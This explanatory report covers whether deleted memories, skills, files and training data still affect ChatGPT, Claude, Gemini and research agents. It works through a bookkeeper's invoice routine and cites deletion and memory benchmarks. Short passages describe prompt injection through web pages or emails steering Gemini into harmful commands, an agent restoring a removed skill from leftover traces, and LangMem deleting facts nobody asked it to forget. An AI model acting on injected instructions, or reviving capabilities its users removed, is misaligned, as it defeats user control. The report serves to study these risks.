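A general question was a poor check on what an assistant had retained, especially for Claude. The wording of specific questions also affected the answers. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to an indirect prompt. A bookkeeper checking whether ChatGPT still has an invoice routine would do better to ask about individual steps, such as credit notes.

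An assistant can also disclose hidden memories to other people. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini, with memory on, send emails for an invented user, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes to the recipients at least once. None of these came from the conversation in which Gemini wrote the email.

### Leakage after complete deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted both the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours, and asked again. The columns below show their mean leakage rates, the share of answers that revealed the right value, averaged over direct and indirect questions and over both kinds of account. The "before" column is for accounts with stored memories intact, and the "after" column is for the test after deletion.

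| Assistant | Before: chats deleted, memories kept | After: both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | About 22.5% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 12.6% | 2.1% |

Deletion reduced leakage from every assistant but did not eliminate it. Claude's leakage rate fell by about five-sixths, but ChatGPT's fell by only about two-fifths. ChatGPT still revealed, for example, that one invented user had ulcerative colitis and was estranged from their parents.

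Copilot's average combines two very different results. After deletion, its leakage on direct questions fell from 33.3% to 1.9% in the accounts with pasted text, but only from 24.8% to 23.8% in accounts where users had mentioned details in passing. The reason for the difference is unclear. Deletion may have failed in a particular account, and with only two invented users, one such failure could change the average considerably.

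### Guesses and missing controls

The simplest way to measure guessing is to put the same questions to accounts that never received the details. Jarin and colleagues describe no such control accounts and rely on the unusual values instead. This works well for a rare illness or an invented name, but less well for attributes with few possible answers, such as gender, relationship status or how often someone drinks. Relationship status and alcohol use were among the main things ChatGPT leaked after deletion in the accounts with pasted text.

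Ohrimenko measured how often models guess correctly by questioning two small OpenAI models that had no memory of the user. They correctly answered 1% to 2% of questions about invented people's personal facts and about a third of the questions about fictional authors, so the guessing rate depends heavily on the questions. Guesses could account for most of Claude's 2.1%, and perhaps most of Gemini's 3.7%. They are much less likely to explain ChatGPT's 17.8%, given how specific some of the details were.

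The questioning itself may also have raised the rates. Jarin and colleagues left the accounts on their default settings, which turn memory on. If memory stayed on after the deletion, an assistant could have saved a correct guess and repeated it in later answers.

### Timing and product changes

The 48-hour wait may have been too short for ChatGPT. In accounts with a separate chat-history setting, OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats, so some of the leakage may be due to slow deletion. Asking again a month later would have shown whether the details had disappeared.

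The deletion steps may also have missed part of ChatGPT's memory. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers used "delete all chats" and then deleted everything under saved memories. But Dreaming V3 began rolling out in June, so the free test accounts may have switched to it partway through the audit. If so, deleting the saved memories could have left a synthesized memory in place.

The appendix lists no deletion steps for Replika, which makes its 15.4% difficult to interpret.

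The result for Claude applies to the older daily summary, because the audit ended before Anthropic introduced topic files in August. Anthropic said that this summary dropped deleted chats within 24 hours, but after Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and not the memories, Claude's memory page still showed a quarter of the attributes. They may have checked before the summary updated; the paper does not make clear whether the 48-hour wait applied to this setting.

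The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT could still use some deleted information two days later. It is weaker evidence for ranking the five assistants, and it cannot show where the surviving details were stored.

### Summaries that survive their sources

Laboratory systems let researchers trace a surviving detail to a particular copy. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) also included a control that FORGETMENOT lacks. The researchers ran the same assistant twice for each of 200 invented users. In one run, the user gave the assistant a secret code, the system added the message to a summary, and the researchers deleted the original message. In the control run, a neutral message replaced the one containing the code. The researchers then asked for the code in both runs.

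The assistant that had received the code revealed it in 68% of cases after the original message had been deleted, while the control never revealed it. The results were similar, at 64% and zero, for another 200 users with different names and wording. In a system without summaries, deleting the original message left nothing to recover.

These summaries were just the old messages joined together, so they contained the code word for word. In a second, more demanding experiment, Saleh and colleagues divided each code into a region, a word and a number, stored the parts separately, and made the rule for combining them available. The complete code appeared nowhere in the assistant's memory, but three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the system had stored only the region and the word, no model produced the full code, though the models usually revealed those two parts.

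Recovery fell to zero when the researchers deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the original message. They could do this because their system kept a complete record of which summaries came from which messages. A commercial assistant would need a similar record to delete derived memories reliably.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested summaries written by a language model, which is closer to how commercial assistants work. They hid random codes in long chat histories and had the model extract the key personal facts. When they deleted only the original text, they could still recover the code from the summary in about 20% of cases, the same rate as with no deletion. The rate was low only because the model had usually left the code out of the summary. Three remedies each reduced the recovery rate to zero: summarizing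 the cleaned text again, deleting the code from the summary as well, or replacing it with a redaction mark.

Chen and colleagues tested deletion on only 50 histories. They counted only exact copies of a code, so their method would miss paraphrases. For example, if a summary turned "group the supplier's invoices by direct debit" into "one payment can cover several bills", a search for the original words would find nothing, but the assistant would still have the information.

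Pictures can preserve deleted information too. In *MemLeak* (2026), 47% of leaks from stored images involved facts not recoverable from the remaining text. If the bookkeeper uploaded a photo of an annotated bank statement, deleting the written notes would leave the method visible in the photo.

Scoring errors can make deletion look more successful than it was. Saleh and colleagues first scored replies with a program that accepted an answer only in a certain format. It recorded no recoveries for two of the three models, although in one set of tests the secret appeared in 77 of 104 replies from one and 78 of 104 from the other. Anyone who reports zero leakage should therefore also search the full replies.

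### Asking an assistant to forget

A user may tell the assistant to forget something instead of using a deletion control. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such requests on six memory systems that developers can add to AI agents. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 long conversations with 135 requests to forget. Some requests concern a single fact, such as a medical examination, while others cover all financial information or everything from a certain month.

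Each conversation has a control version in which small talk replaces the request to forget a fact. A system gets credit for forgetting the fact only if it could recall it in the control. Otherwise, a system that never stored anything would get a perfect score.

No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) with any of the three language models that Xie and colleagues used. To pass, a system had to withhold the information when asked direct questions and five kinds of trick question, recall unrelated facts, and, for most requests, learn a similar new fact afterwards. This standard is very strict, since one mistake meant failure. On direct questions alone, the systems forgot between 7% and 41% of the items.

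Most of the systems failed because nothing connected the request to a deletion function. The simplest one stored "please forget this" as another message. Another could revise existing notes but not delete them. Replacing an old fact with a new one worked better, and the two stronger models had success rates of at least 62% on direct questions. Trick questions, however, often brought out the old value.

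Only LangMem could remove entries during a conversation, and Xie and colleagues had to enable this function themselves. With one model, LangMem also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. A bookkeeper who asks such a system to forget one client's credit-note rule could also lose another client's.

Xie and colleagues deliberately did not use a delete button or send a deletion command to the store, so BEMULA shows how these systems handle requests made in conversation, not whether their deletion functions work. It did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which have their own ways of acting on such requests.

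### Deleting from a conversation in progress

Even after a memory is completely deleted from the memory store, it may still affect the current conversation. If the assistant has already read the memory, its replies, plans and summaries may reflect it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 280 simulated sessions. In each one, an AI agent read a detail from memory or a tool, used it in later steps, and was then asked to forget it.

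After the researchers deleted the stored record, the agent still revealed or used the detail in 86%, 97% and 100% of cases in the three groups of sessions, exactly as often as when they deleted nothing. When they instead told the agent to forget the detail, at least one of six different questions brought it out every time, although the instruction seemed to work better when they checked it with a single task. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was often enough to bring out the detail.

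Yao and colleagues propose going back to the point just before the detail appeared and replaying the rest of the session without it. They describe a session as a chain in which each state depends on the previous state and the latest input:

R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t))

Here, R(t) is the agent's state after step t, o(t) is the new input, and F is the model and the software around it. If the detail first appears at step τ, the earlier states don't depend on it, so the system can keep them. Every state from τ onward might depend on it, so in a session of T steps the system has to recompute T − τ + 1 states. For example, if the detail appears at step 31 of 40, the system replays ten steps.

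Replay eliminated the leakage in all three groups, as did a full reset that reran the whole session without the detail. The costs were quite different:

| Method | Sessions with leakage | Tokens recomputed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored record | 86% to 100% | 36 |
| Replay from the clean point | 0% | 133 |
| Full reset, reusing cached work | 0% | 202 |
| Full reset from the beginning | 0% | 1,235 |

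Replay needed about a ninth as many tokens as a full reset. It needed only about a third fewer than a reset that reuses the model's cached calculations for the unchanged opening, which is the more realistic comparison. The saving also depended on the sessions used, because half of the steps after the detail appeared were unrelated to it. If all the later steps had depended on the detail, replay would have needed as many tokens as the cached reset.

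Yao and colleagues also tested whether a deleted preference still affected the agent's choices. The user ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrew the objection, and the agent had to choose between them. When the researchers deleted only the stored record, the agent avoided the excluded provider in every trial but never mentioned the preference. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider in 32% of trials, and replay brought the rate back to the same 32%. A test that only searched the agent's replies for the deleted preference would have missed its influence.

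Replay requires saved checkpoints and a record of where each piece of information entered the system. It cannot take back an email the agent has already sent, and it leaves the user's later messages unchanged, even if the user would have written something else without the deleted detail. For an ordinary chat, it is simpler to delete the memory and its sources, close the conversation, and start a new one. Replay would be more useful for an agent that has been working on a task for weeks.

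### Facts and procedures

Almost all these tests look for facts, such as an illness, a code or an address. None of them tested whether an assistant could still carry out a routine that a user had developed with it over several months, after the material was deleted. An assistant can forget a routine only in part. It might lose the rule for credit notes but still group direct debits, or follow a step correctly without being able to describe it.

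Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, come closest to testing a deletion procedure. They removed a skill from an AI agent's list of available skills but left traces of it elsewhere, such as in old transcripts, archives and memory entries. They counted the skill as restored only when the agent produced a concrete result, such as a working helper file or a new entry in the skill list.

Without any defense, the skill returned in all 88 test cases. Cleaning up the traces and blocking suspicious attempts to restore the skill reduced the number to ten. Shan and colleagues designed every case with a route to recovery, so the first result shows that a removed skill can return but doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice. The skills were also ready-made, whereas the bookkeeper and the assistant worked out theirs through trial and error.

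There is also little evidence about what happens long after deletion. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for removing information from models and agents, notes that an audit of leftover memories did not test whether they recur over time. This matters for assistants that keep rewriting their memories in the background, because a routine that is absent two days after deletion could return when the assistant next processes an old file.

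A direct test would use two accounts with the same model, settings and tools. The bookkeeper would develop the invoice routine in one account over four months, while the other account handled unrelated work. The researchers would then delete the routine and its sources from the first account, give both accounts the same new bank statements, and count the wrong matches. They would also count the corrections each account needed to produce a correct ledger, because a partly deleted routine might be quicker to relearn. To catch slow deletion or the routine's return, they would repeat the test with new statements after a month and again several months later, using new copies of both accounts each time so that earlier tests could not reteach the routine.

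## Skills, files and code outside the memory settings

Resetting Claude's memory deletes a bookkeeper's topic file on matching invoices, but the steps for matching them may remain in a skill, a script or an exported copy of the old memory. ChatGPT and Gemini also keep material outside their memory settings, so removing the steps from any of the three assistants means deleting them in several places.

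| Store | Who writes it | Does a memory reset clear it? | Where to delete it | Date of description (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT skills | The user, or ChatGPT on request | No | The workspace's admin page for skills | December |
| Claude skills | The user, or Claude on request or from a recording | No | Customize > Skills | November |
| Gemini skills | The user, or Gemini on request | No | Skills manager | November |
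| ChatGPT Library files | ChatGPT, which saves eligible files automatically | No | Library, then Trash | November |
| Gemini's remote computer | Gemini, while it works on tasks | No | Task settings | Late October |
| Gemini's remote browser sign-ins | Gemini, after the user signs in | No | Task settings | Late October |
| Gemini schedules | The user, or Gemini on request | No | Schedules page | July |
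| Claude Code and Codex files | The user or the agent | No | The folder that holds them | Undated |
| Exported memories | The user | No | Wherever the user saved them | Late August |
| Chats imported into Gemini | The user | Only if the user deletes Gemini activity | Gemini Apps activity | Late October |
| Weights of later models | The provider, through training | No | Users cannot delete them | Undated |

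### What a skill contains

A skill is a saved package of instructions, sometimes with code and files, that an assistant reuses for one kind of task. Anthropic launched skills for Claude in October 2025, and ChatGPT and Gemini now use the same basic format. The main part is a text file called SKILL.md. OpenAI's *Using skills* (2026) explains that this file typically lists what the user has to provide, the steps to follow, the format of the result and any final checks. One of OpenAI's suggested uses is "finance reconciliation logic", which is what the bookkeeper has worked out. Their file might look like this:

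```
---
name: Invoice matching
description: Match a client's monthly invoices to its bank statement
---
1. Deduct credit notes from the invoices they refer to.
2. Group the invoices that a single direct debit covers.
3. Match the totals. Treat differences of a few cents on
   foreign invoices as rounding.
4. List anything left over for the bookkeeper to check.
```

Claude reads a skill in stages, according to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*. It first reads only the name (up to 64 characters) and description (up to 200). If the description fits the user's request, Claude reads the instructions, and it opens any reference files only when the task needs them. An account can therefore hold many skills without filling the context window.

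A skill can also include scripts. The bookkeeper could add a short program that reads the bank statement and finds every set of invoices that adds up to one payment. The script performs the same calculation each time, whereas a model following written steps has to apply each rule correctly every month. A new model that had never seen the invoice chats could also run the script.

A skill may contain the same text as a memory entry. The bookkeeper could paste Claude's topic file on invoices into a SKILL.md file almost unchanged. The routine would then be in both files, and resetting memory would delete only the topic file.

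Claude's skills require code execution. Incognito chats in the new interface can't run code, so the invoice skill probably would not work there. It should work as usual in an ordinary chat with memory paused.

### Who writes and approves a skill

All three assistants can write a skill for the user. In ChatGPT, the user can ask for one in a chat. ChatGPT then asks follow-up questions and prompts the user to install the result, according to OpenAI's help page *Skills in ChatGPT* (December 2026). Once the skill is installed, ChatGPT can use it automatically. ChatGPT can also modify existing skills, though OpenAI does not specify whether the user has to approve each change. Skills were available in ChatGPT only on the Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans.

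Claude can build a skill by watching the user work. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, users of the Mac app can record their screen for about ten minutes in Cowork while they do a task and explain it aloud. Anthropic says that Claude then proposes a new skill, or changes to an existing one if the recording overlaps with it, and the user can accept or dismiss the proposal. For example, if a bookkeeper who already has an invoice skill records how they match October's invoices, including a new step for refunds, Claude might offer to add that step to the skill.

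Anthropic does not keep the video or audio, but screenshots remain in the Cowork task until the user deletes the task. The screenshots could show a client's bank statement, and a bookkeeper who removes the skill would also have to delete the task to remove them. Users can also ask Claude to draft a skill in a chat and then edit the draft.

Gemini users can ask for a new skill in an ordinary chat, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*. In August, Android Authority reported that Gemini could also edit an existing SKILL.md file through conversation. Google does not mention a separate approval step on its product page, so the user's request may be the only approval Gemini needs.

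In each of these cases, a person starts the process. By contrast, in the two studies of ChatGPT accounts, ChatGPT had saved about 95% of memory entries without an explicit request. A skill is therefore less likely than a memory to appear without the user's knowledge. But users may approve a skill without reading it closely, especially if it contains code. The assistant then decides when to use it, and a skill with a wrong rule for credit notes could affect every client's ledger.

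### Sharing and deleting skills

A ChatGPT user can share a skill with particular colleagues, a group or the whole workspace. Some members may also have permission to install skills for others, and OpenAI says ChatGPT then uses these skills automatically. An employee could therefore get the invoice routine without installing it themselves.

ChatGPT scans uploaded skills and blocks those that appear risky. The scan is meant to catch dangerous content or behavior, so it probably wouldn't detect an incorrect accounting rule. OpenAI gives administrators a page that shows who owns each skill and how often people have used it in the past 30 days. If an administrator deletes a skill there, everyone who had access loses it. But administrators can also download skills, and someone with permission to upload files could restore a deleted skill from a downloaded copy.

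Claude has two ways to share a skill, and later changes are handled differently in each. A colleague who receives a skill directly has to turn it on and cannot edit it. The colleague automatically gets any changes the owner makes later, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, so their original approval also covers steps they have never seen.

Publishing a skill gives the organization control over it. If the organization requires review, everyone keeps using the approved version until a reviewer accepts a new one. An accounting firm would do better to publish its invoice skill than to share it, because a second person would check a change to the credit-note rule before it affected every client's books.

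Claude users can delete a skill or switch it off, which keeps the file but makes it unavailable to Claude. They can download a custom skill before doing either. Anthropic advises anyone moving a personal account into a Team or Enterprise organization to download their custom skills first, because the skills do not move with the account. After such a move, a forgotten copy of a skill may remain in the user's downloads folder.

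Skills that a user has enabled also work in Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. A bookkeeper who has reset memory could find that Claude still follows a routine from an old skill when working on a ledger in Excel. They can prevent this by switching off or deleting the skill in their Claude settings.

In Gemini, skills are replacing Gems. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* that Gems on personal accounts became read-only on November 17 and will disappear on December 17, 2026. Google automatically turns Gems' instructions and supported files into draft skills. If the bookkeeper stored the invoice routine in a Gem in October, it should reappear as a draft skill, even if they have since deleted Gemini's memories. Users can now attach files of up to 100 MB to a skill and let others view or edit it.

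Google also stores skills separately in other products. Gemini in Chrome has its own page for editing and deleting them. In Gemini Enterprise, the business product, skills are off by default, and administrators can require approval before members share one, according to Google's *Manage skills*. A bookkeeper who uses more than one of these products may need to check each for the routine.

### Files in ChatGPT's Library

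ChatGPT automatically saves many of the files that users upload or create in a chat to a collection called Library, or Space on eligible Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* states that deleting a chat does not delete a file saved there. The bookkeeper may still have the bank statements and finished ledgers in Library after deleting all four invoice chats and resetting memory. Free accounts can store up to 512 MB, and Pro accounts up to 100 GB.

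A finished ledger can replace written instructions. The bookkeeper could attach September's ledger to a new chat and ask ChatGPT to prepare October's in the same way. This works with memory off because the user supplies the file.

When Memory is on, ChatGPT may also use saved files without being asked. Some workspace owners can stop ChatGPT from referring to Library files automatically, but members can still attach the files themselves.

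A deleted file goes to Trash, where the user can restore it for up to 30 days. Choosing "Delete forever" removes that option. Deleting a file from Library also removes it from any project that uses it, though some of its content may remain in chats.

Files in custom GPTs and projects have their own retention rules. OpenAI keeps a GPT's files until someone deletes the GPT. It keeps a project file until someone deletes the file or the project, or until a workspace policy removes the file.

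In ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces with a retention policy, Library files can expire even if people use them regularly, because opening or downloading a file does not restart its retention period. A routine saved only in a Library file could therefore disappear while people still use it. In Claude Enterprise, opening a chat restarts its retention period, so a routine saved in a chat could last as long as someone kept opening it.

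### Gemini's remote computer

Gemini can carry out longer jobs through a feature called Tasks, formerly Gemini Spark. For some jobs, it runs code on a remote computer. Google says Gemini keeps .md files, code and other information there to make later tasks easier. For example, if Gemini wrote a program to match September's invoices, it could find the program again in October.

This store is closer to memory than to skills, because Gemini fills it while working and Google does not describe a step where the user approves each file. But its contents can be more useful than a memory entry. If Gemini has only a note that one supplier collects several invoices together, it still has to do the matching, which a saved program can do for it.

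Deleting Gemini activity or switching off Keep Activity does not affect the files on the remote computer. Gemini cannot use that computer while Keep Activity is off, but the invoice program stays there and may be available again once the setting is back on. To remove the program, the user has to clear the files in Task settings.

According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page from before the name change, switching off the whole feature also deletes the remote computer's data, but not tasks, their conversation threads, or files that Gemini created or updated for them. The program would be gone, but a finished ledger in Google Drive and the thread in which the bookkeeper explained the steps would remain. Gemini could use either to write the program again.

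Google recommends clearing the remote computer's files and the browser data partly for security. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions that mislead an AI agent, an attack called prompt injection. Google warns that such instructions could make Gemini run a harmful command or install compromised software that keeps leaking data. Clearing the files and browser data helps protect against this by removing material that could affect a later session.

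### Schedules and signed-in browser sessions

Gemini users can schedule tasks to run at set times or when something happens, such as an email arriving. In July 2026, they could have up to 50 active schedules, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. The bookkeeper might schedule a task for the first of each month and include the full matching instructions. These instructions are part of the schedule, so Gemini could still follow them after losing every memory of the invoice chats.

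A user can permanently stop a schedule by deleting it on the Schedules page. Deleting the task's thread also deletes every schedule in it. Turning off the feature only pauses the schedules, and they resume automatically when the user turns it back on. Canceling the subscription also pauses them.

Gemini can also use a remote browser. If a website asks for a password, the user takes control and signs in. Gemini then saves the site's cookies for future sessions, including those that keep the user signed in. These cookies may let Gemini open a supplier's website and download invoices it otherwise could not reach, even though they contain no bookkeeping knowledge. If Gemini also has the matching program, it might be able to do the whole job.

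Google may delete the cookies automatically. Users can also delete them in Task settings, which signs Gemini out of every site in the remote browser but doesn't affect the user's own copy of Chrome. If Gemini works in that copy instead, it can access the sites the user is signed in to, and the user has to clear the data in Chrome.

### Files that coding agents read

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents that can work with files on the user's computer. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads a similar file called AGENTS.md. People usually write these files, but the agents can edit them too. Both agents can also keep notes from earlier sessions in local files. Resetting memory in the Claude or ChatGPT app does not delete any of these files, so the user has to find and remove them.

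A bookkeeper might use an AI agent to maintain a script that matches payments to statements. In the instruction file, the bookkeeper could ask the agent to run the script on each new statement and list any unmatched payments. If the bookkeeper deleted the script but kept the instruction file, the agent would still have a description of what to rebuild.

Claude Code loads skills from several folders. According to Anthropic, a skill in the user's personal folder works in all their projects, while one in a project folder works only in that project. If two have the same name, the personal skill overrides the project skill, and a skill managed by the organization overrides both. As a result, a user who deletes a personal invoice skill may find Claude Code using an older version with the same name from the project folder.

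Claude Code can also load the skills that a user has enabled in the Claude app. It checks for changes about every ten minutes, and changes sync only from the app to Claude Code. If the user deletes a skill in the app, Claude Code should therefore soon stop loading it from there, but any copy in Claude Code's own folders would remain.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* suggests that teams can share skills through version control, which records every change to a set of files so that people can return to an earlier version. If someone deletes the invoice skill from the current version, it remains in that record, and colleagues may have copies on their own computers.

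Approval also works differently for coding agents. Claude Code can write a skill file like any other file, and whether it asks first depends on the user's permission settings. If a user lets it edit files freely, it could change its own instructions without asking.

### Exporting and importing memory

A user can take a memory out of an assistant and put it back later. For example, when Claude's memory moved to topic files in August 2026, Anthropic let users export the old memory until September 9 and paste missing parts back.

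Suppose the bookkeeper exported their memory in August and reset Claude in October. The reset would leave Claude with no topic files, but it would not affect the exported text on the bookkeeper's laptop. They could paste that text into a chat and ask Claude to remember the section on invoices, and Claude would have the routine again in the next conversation. The September 9 deadline applied to making the export, so a copy saved before then would still work.

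To remove an ability from an assistant, a user has to find every copy of the text that provides it, including copies in emails, documents and other people's accounts.

Users can also move memories to a competing assistant. In March 2026, Google introduced tools for importing memories and chat history from ChatGPT and Claude (eWeek, *Google Launches Gemini ‘Switching’ Tools to Import ChatGPT, Claude Data*, 2026). Imported chats may include the final routine as well as the failed attempts that explain why each step is there.

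Google saves imported material in the user's Gemini activity and may use it to train its models, even if the user had opted out of training in ChatGPT or Claude. Users can delete imported chats one at a time or delete everything that came from the same file.

A SKILL.md file is even easier to move, because different assistants can read the format. The bookkeeper could download the invoice skill from Claude and upload it to Gemini. They may have to adjust any script it includes, but the written steps should need little change.

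### Training on users' chats

Providers also use some chats to train later models. OpenAI may train on chats and uploaded files from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls. For its business plans, OpenAI does not by default use data shared with a skill to improve its models. Anthropic trains on chats from Claude's personal plans only if the user allows it.

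In Gemini, Google may train its models on a user's chats and uploads while the Keep Activity setting is on. It uses audio, Gemini Live videos and shared screens to improve its services only if the user opts in. Turning Keep Activity off excludes future chats from training unless the user sends feedback, but the user also loses the remote computer and connected apps. Temporary chats are exempt from training even while Keep Activity is on.

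Google's settings do not cover everything. It may process chats into anonymized data to improve its services whatever the user chooses.

Turning off training or deleting a chat can keep that chat out of future training, but it does not change a model that has already learned from it. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. In a simplified form, each step is:

w(k + 1) = w(k) − η g(w(k), x(k))

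w(k) is the set of weights before step k, and x(k) is the batch of text used in that step. The gradient g gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on that text. The small number η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction.

If the invoice chat is in x(k), it affects the weights w(k + 1). The next step starts from those weights, so the chat also slightly affects what the model learns from every later batch. Deleting the text from the provider's servers removes x(k) from the training data but doesn't change the final weights.

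The provider would have to return to step k and repeat the rest of the training to get exactly the weights that the model would have had without the chat. Yao and colleagues tested a similar replay method for a conversation in progress, but retraining a large model takes far more computation than replaying a few steps of a chat. Researchers have developed methods, known as machine unlearning, that try to approximate the result with less computation.

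Training is also slower than memory, and it affects everyone who uses the later model. The invoice chats would be a tiny part of the training data. They might make the new model slightly better at reconciling ledgers, but the model would be unlikely to learn how one small firm's supplier collects its payments.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test what it has learned from users' chats, but cannot test the memories, skills and files that each user adds later.

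A new model can also make deletion look less successful than it was. If the bookkeeper removes every copy of the routine and a model released the following spring groups the direct debits correctly at the first attempt, the deletion may still have worked, because the new model could be better at bookkeeping.

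## How much stored experience improves performance

In controlled tests, models have usually solved more new tasks with a good store of past experience than without one, often improving their success rate by 5 to 20 percentage points. Some stores made them worse, and nearly all the evidence comes from research systems, not from the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The benefit also depends on what the model can already do. For example, a stored routine for matching invoices can make a large difference to a model that gets them wrong, but may only save time for one that already matches them correctly.

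### Recall, ability and cost

Stored experience can help an assistant recall a fact about the user, complete a task it would otherwise fail, or do a familiar task with less work. Only the second of these is a gain in ability. OpenAI's recall scores for ChatGPT, for example, measure how well it remembers facts, so they don't show whether its ability has improved.

*Magnolia* (2026) reports a chemistry agent's results on the same tasks with and without its long-term memory. On a task that involved configuring a molecular simulation, two runs of one model without memory passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four runs with memory passed all 10. The researchers had taken the answer key from the agent's memory, so the agent could look up settings it had recorded earlier. The result is good evidence of recall, but it doesn't show whether the agent could configure an unfamiliar simulation.

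A strong model may not need a specially built store for recall. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared Mem0, an add-on that extracts facts from a conversation in advance, with giving the model the full conversation. Mem0 did better only with GPT-4o-mini, not with the much newer GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5. Building the store also cost more than answering every question from the full conversation. However, the test covered a single conversation, and several months of chats may not fit in a context window.

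### Measuring accumulated capability

Accumulated capability is the success rate with the store minus the success rate with the store empty:

C = S(full) − S(empty)

Both rates must come from the same model, tools, instructions and tasks. The tasks must also be new, because an assistant could copy the answer to one it had already solved.

Suppose an examiner gives the bookkeeper's assistant 50 bank statements after four months of use. The store already holds finished ledgers for ten of them, and the other 40 are new. The examiner runs each statement once with the store and once without it. With illustrative numbers, the results might be:

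| Statements | Correct with empty store | Correct with full store | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 new | 12 (30%) | 28 (70%) | 40 points |
| 10 already solved in the store | 3 (30%) | 10 (100%) | 70 points |
| All 50 | 15 (30%) | 38 (76%) | 46 points |

The accumulated capability is 40 points. The figure for all 50 statements is higher because the assistant could copy ten of the ledgers.

The examiner should also compare the results with and without the store for each statement. Of the 40 new statements, the assistant might get 18 right only with the store and 2 right only without it, which gives the same net gain of 16 statements, or 40 percentage points. With so few statements, the 95% confidence interval for that gain would run from about 22 to 58 points. The examiner should look at the two losses as well, since a stored rule may have misled the assistant.

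The assistant got ten new statements right both with and without stored experience. If it needed 25 steps for each of these without stored experience and 18 with it, stored experience also reduced the number of steps for statements the assistant could already get right.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, also use a normalized gain, which divides the difference by the room for improvement:

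g = (S(full) − S(empty)) / (1 − S(empty))

In the example, g is 40/70, or 57%. Using g makes it easier to compare models that start from different levels, since a model that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

Researchers have to take some care to keep the store empty when they test a model without memory. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a new session, working folder and memory space for each of these runs, and lets nothing from one run reach the next. Otherwise, a second attempt could use notes from the first, and the researchers would mistake the benefit for the model's own ability.

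### Lessons that agents write for themselves

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), models kept a page of notes as they worked through a series of questions. Each model chose which methods and pieces of code to save, without seeing the correct answers. The instructions covered problem solving and the use of code, so they could help by themselves. A control condition therefore used the same instructions with a page that was always empty.

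The largest gain was in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 19% of the puzzles with no saved notes and 99% with them. Early in the series, it wrote a short program that tried every combination, then reused the program for almost every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working through the arithmetic in text and hardly improved.

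| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | Empty page | Notes (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10% | 19% | 99% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | GPT-4o | 20% | 36.7% | 40% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Equation puzzles | GPT-4o | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Engineering questions | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

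A good part of some improvements came from the new instructions, which helped even without stored notes. Claude's AIME score more than doubled, but the instructions accounted for half of the increase, and the notes added only four correct answers out of 30. Both models date from 2024. A newer model might write the search program for the Game of 24 on its first attempt, and the notes would then add nothing.

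On longer and more varied tasks, the gains were smaller. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested agents on websites (the WebArena benchmark) and on real software bugs (SWE-Bench-Verified). After each task, the agent judged whether it had succeeded and wrote short lessons for later ones. The same models also did the tasks without a store:

| Test | Model | Success without store | Success with store | Steps without store | Steps with store |
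|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Websites | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Software bugs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| Software bugs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 | 19.8 |

Stored experience helped the agent complete more tasks and use fewer steps, but the reduction in steps is hard to measure. On shopping websites, successful runs took an average of 4.7 steps with stored experience and 6.8 without it. These averages cover different tasks because the agent succeeded on more tasks with stored experience. Comparing only the tasks it solved both with and without stored experience would give a more reliable measure.

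The lessons helped even though the agent judged its own work on the shopping tasks correctly only 73% of the time. Lessons from failed attempts also raised the success rate on these tasks, from 46.5% to 49.7%. For the bookkeeper, a note on why matching by amount went wrong in the first month might be worth keeping alongside the final routine.

In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe ACE, a system that keeps a list of separate lessons and edits them one at a time. They tested it on AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps such as email. ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5% with practice on separate training tasks, and to 56.1% without it. The agent never saw the correct answers, but it could tell whether its code had run.

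### Skills that people write

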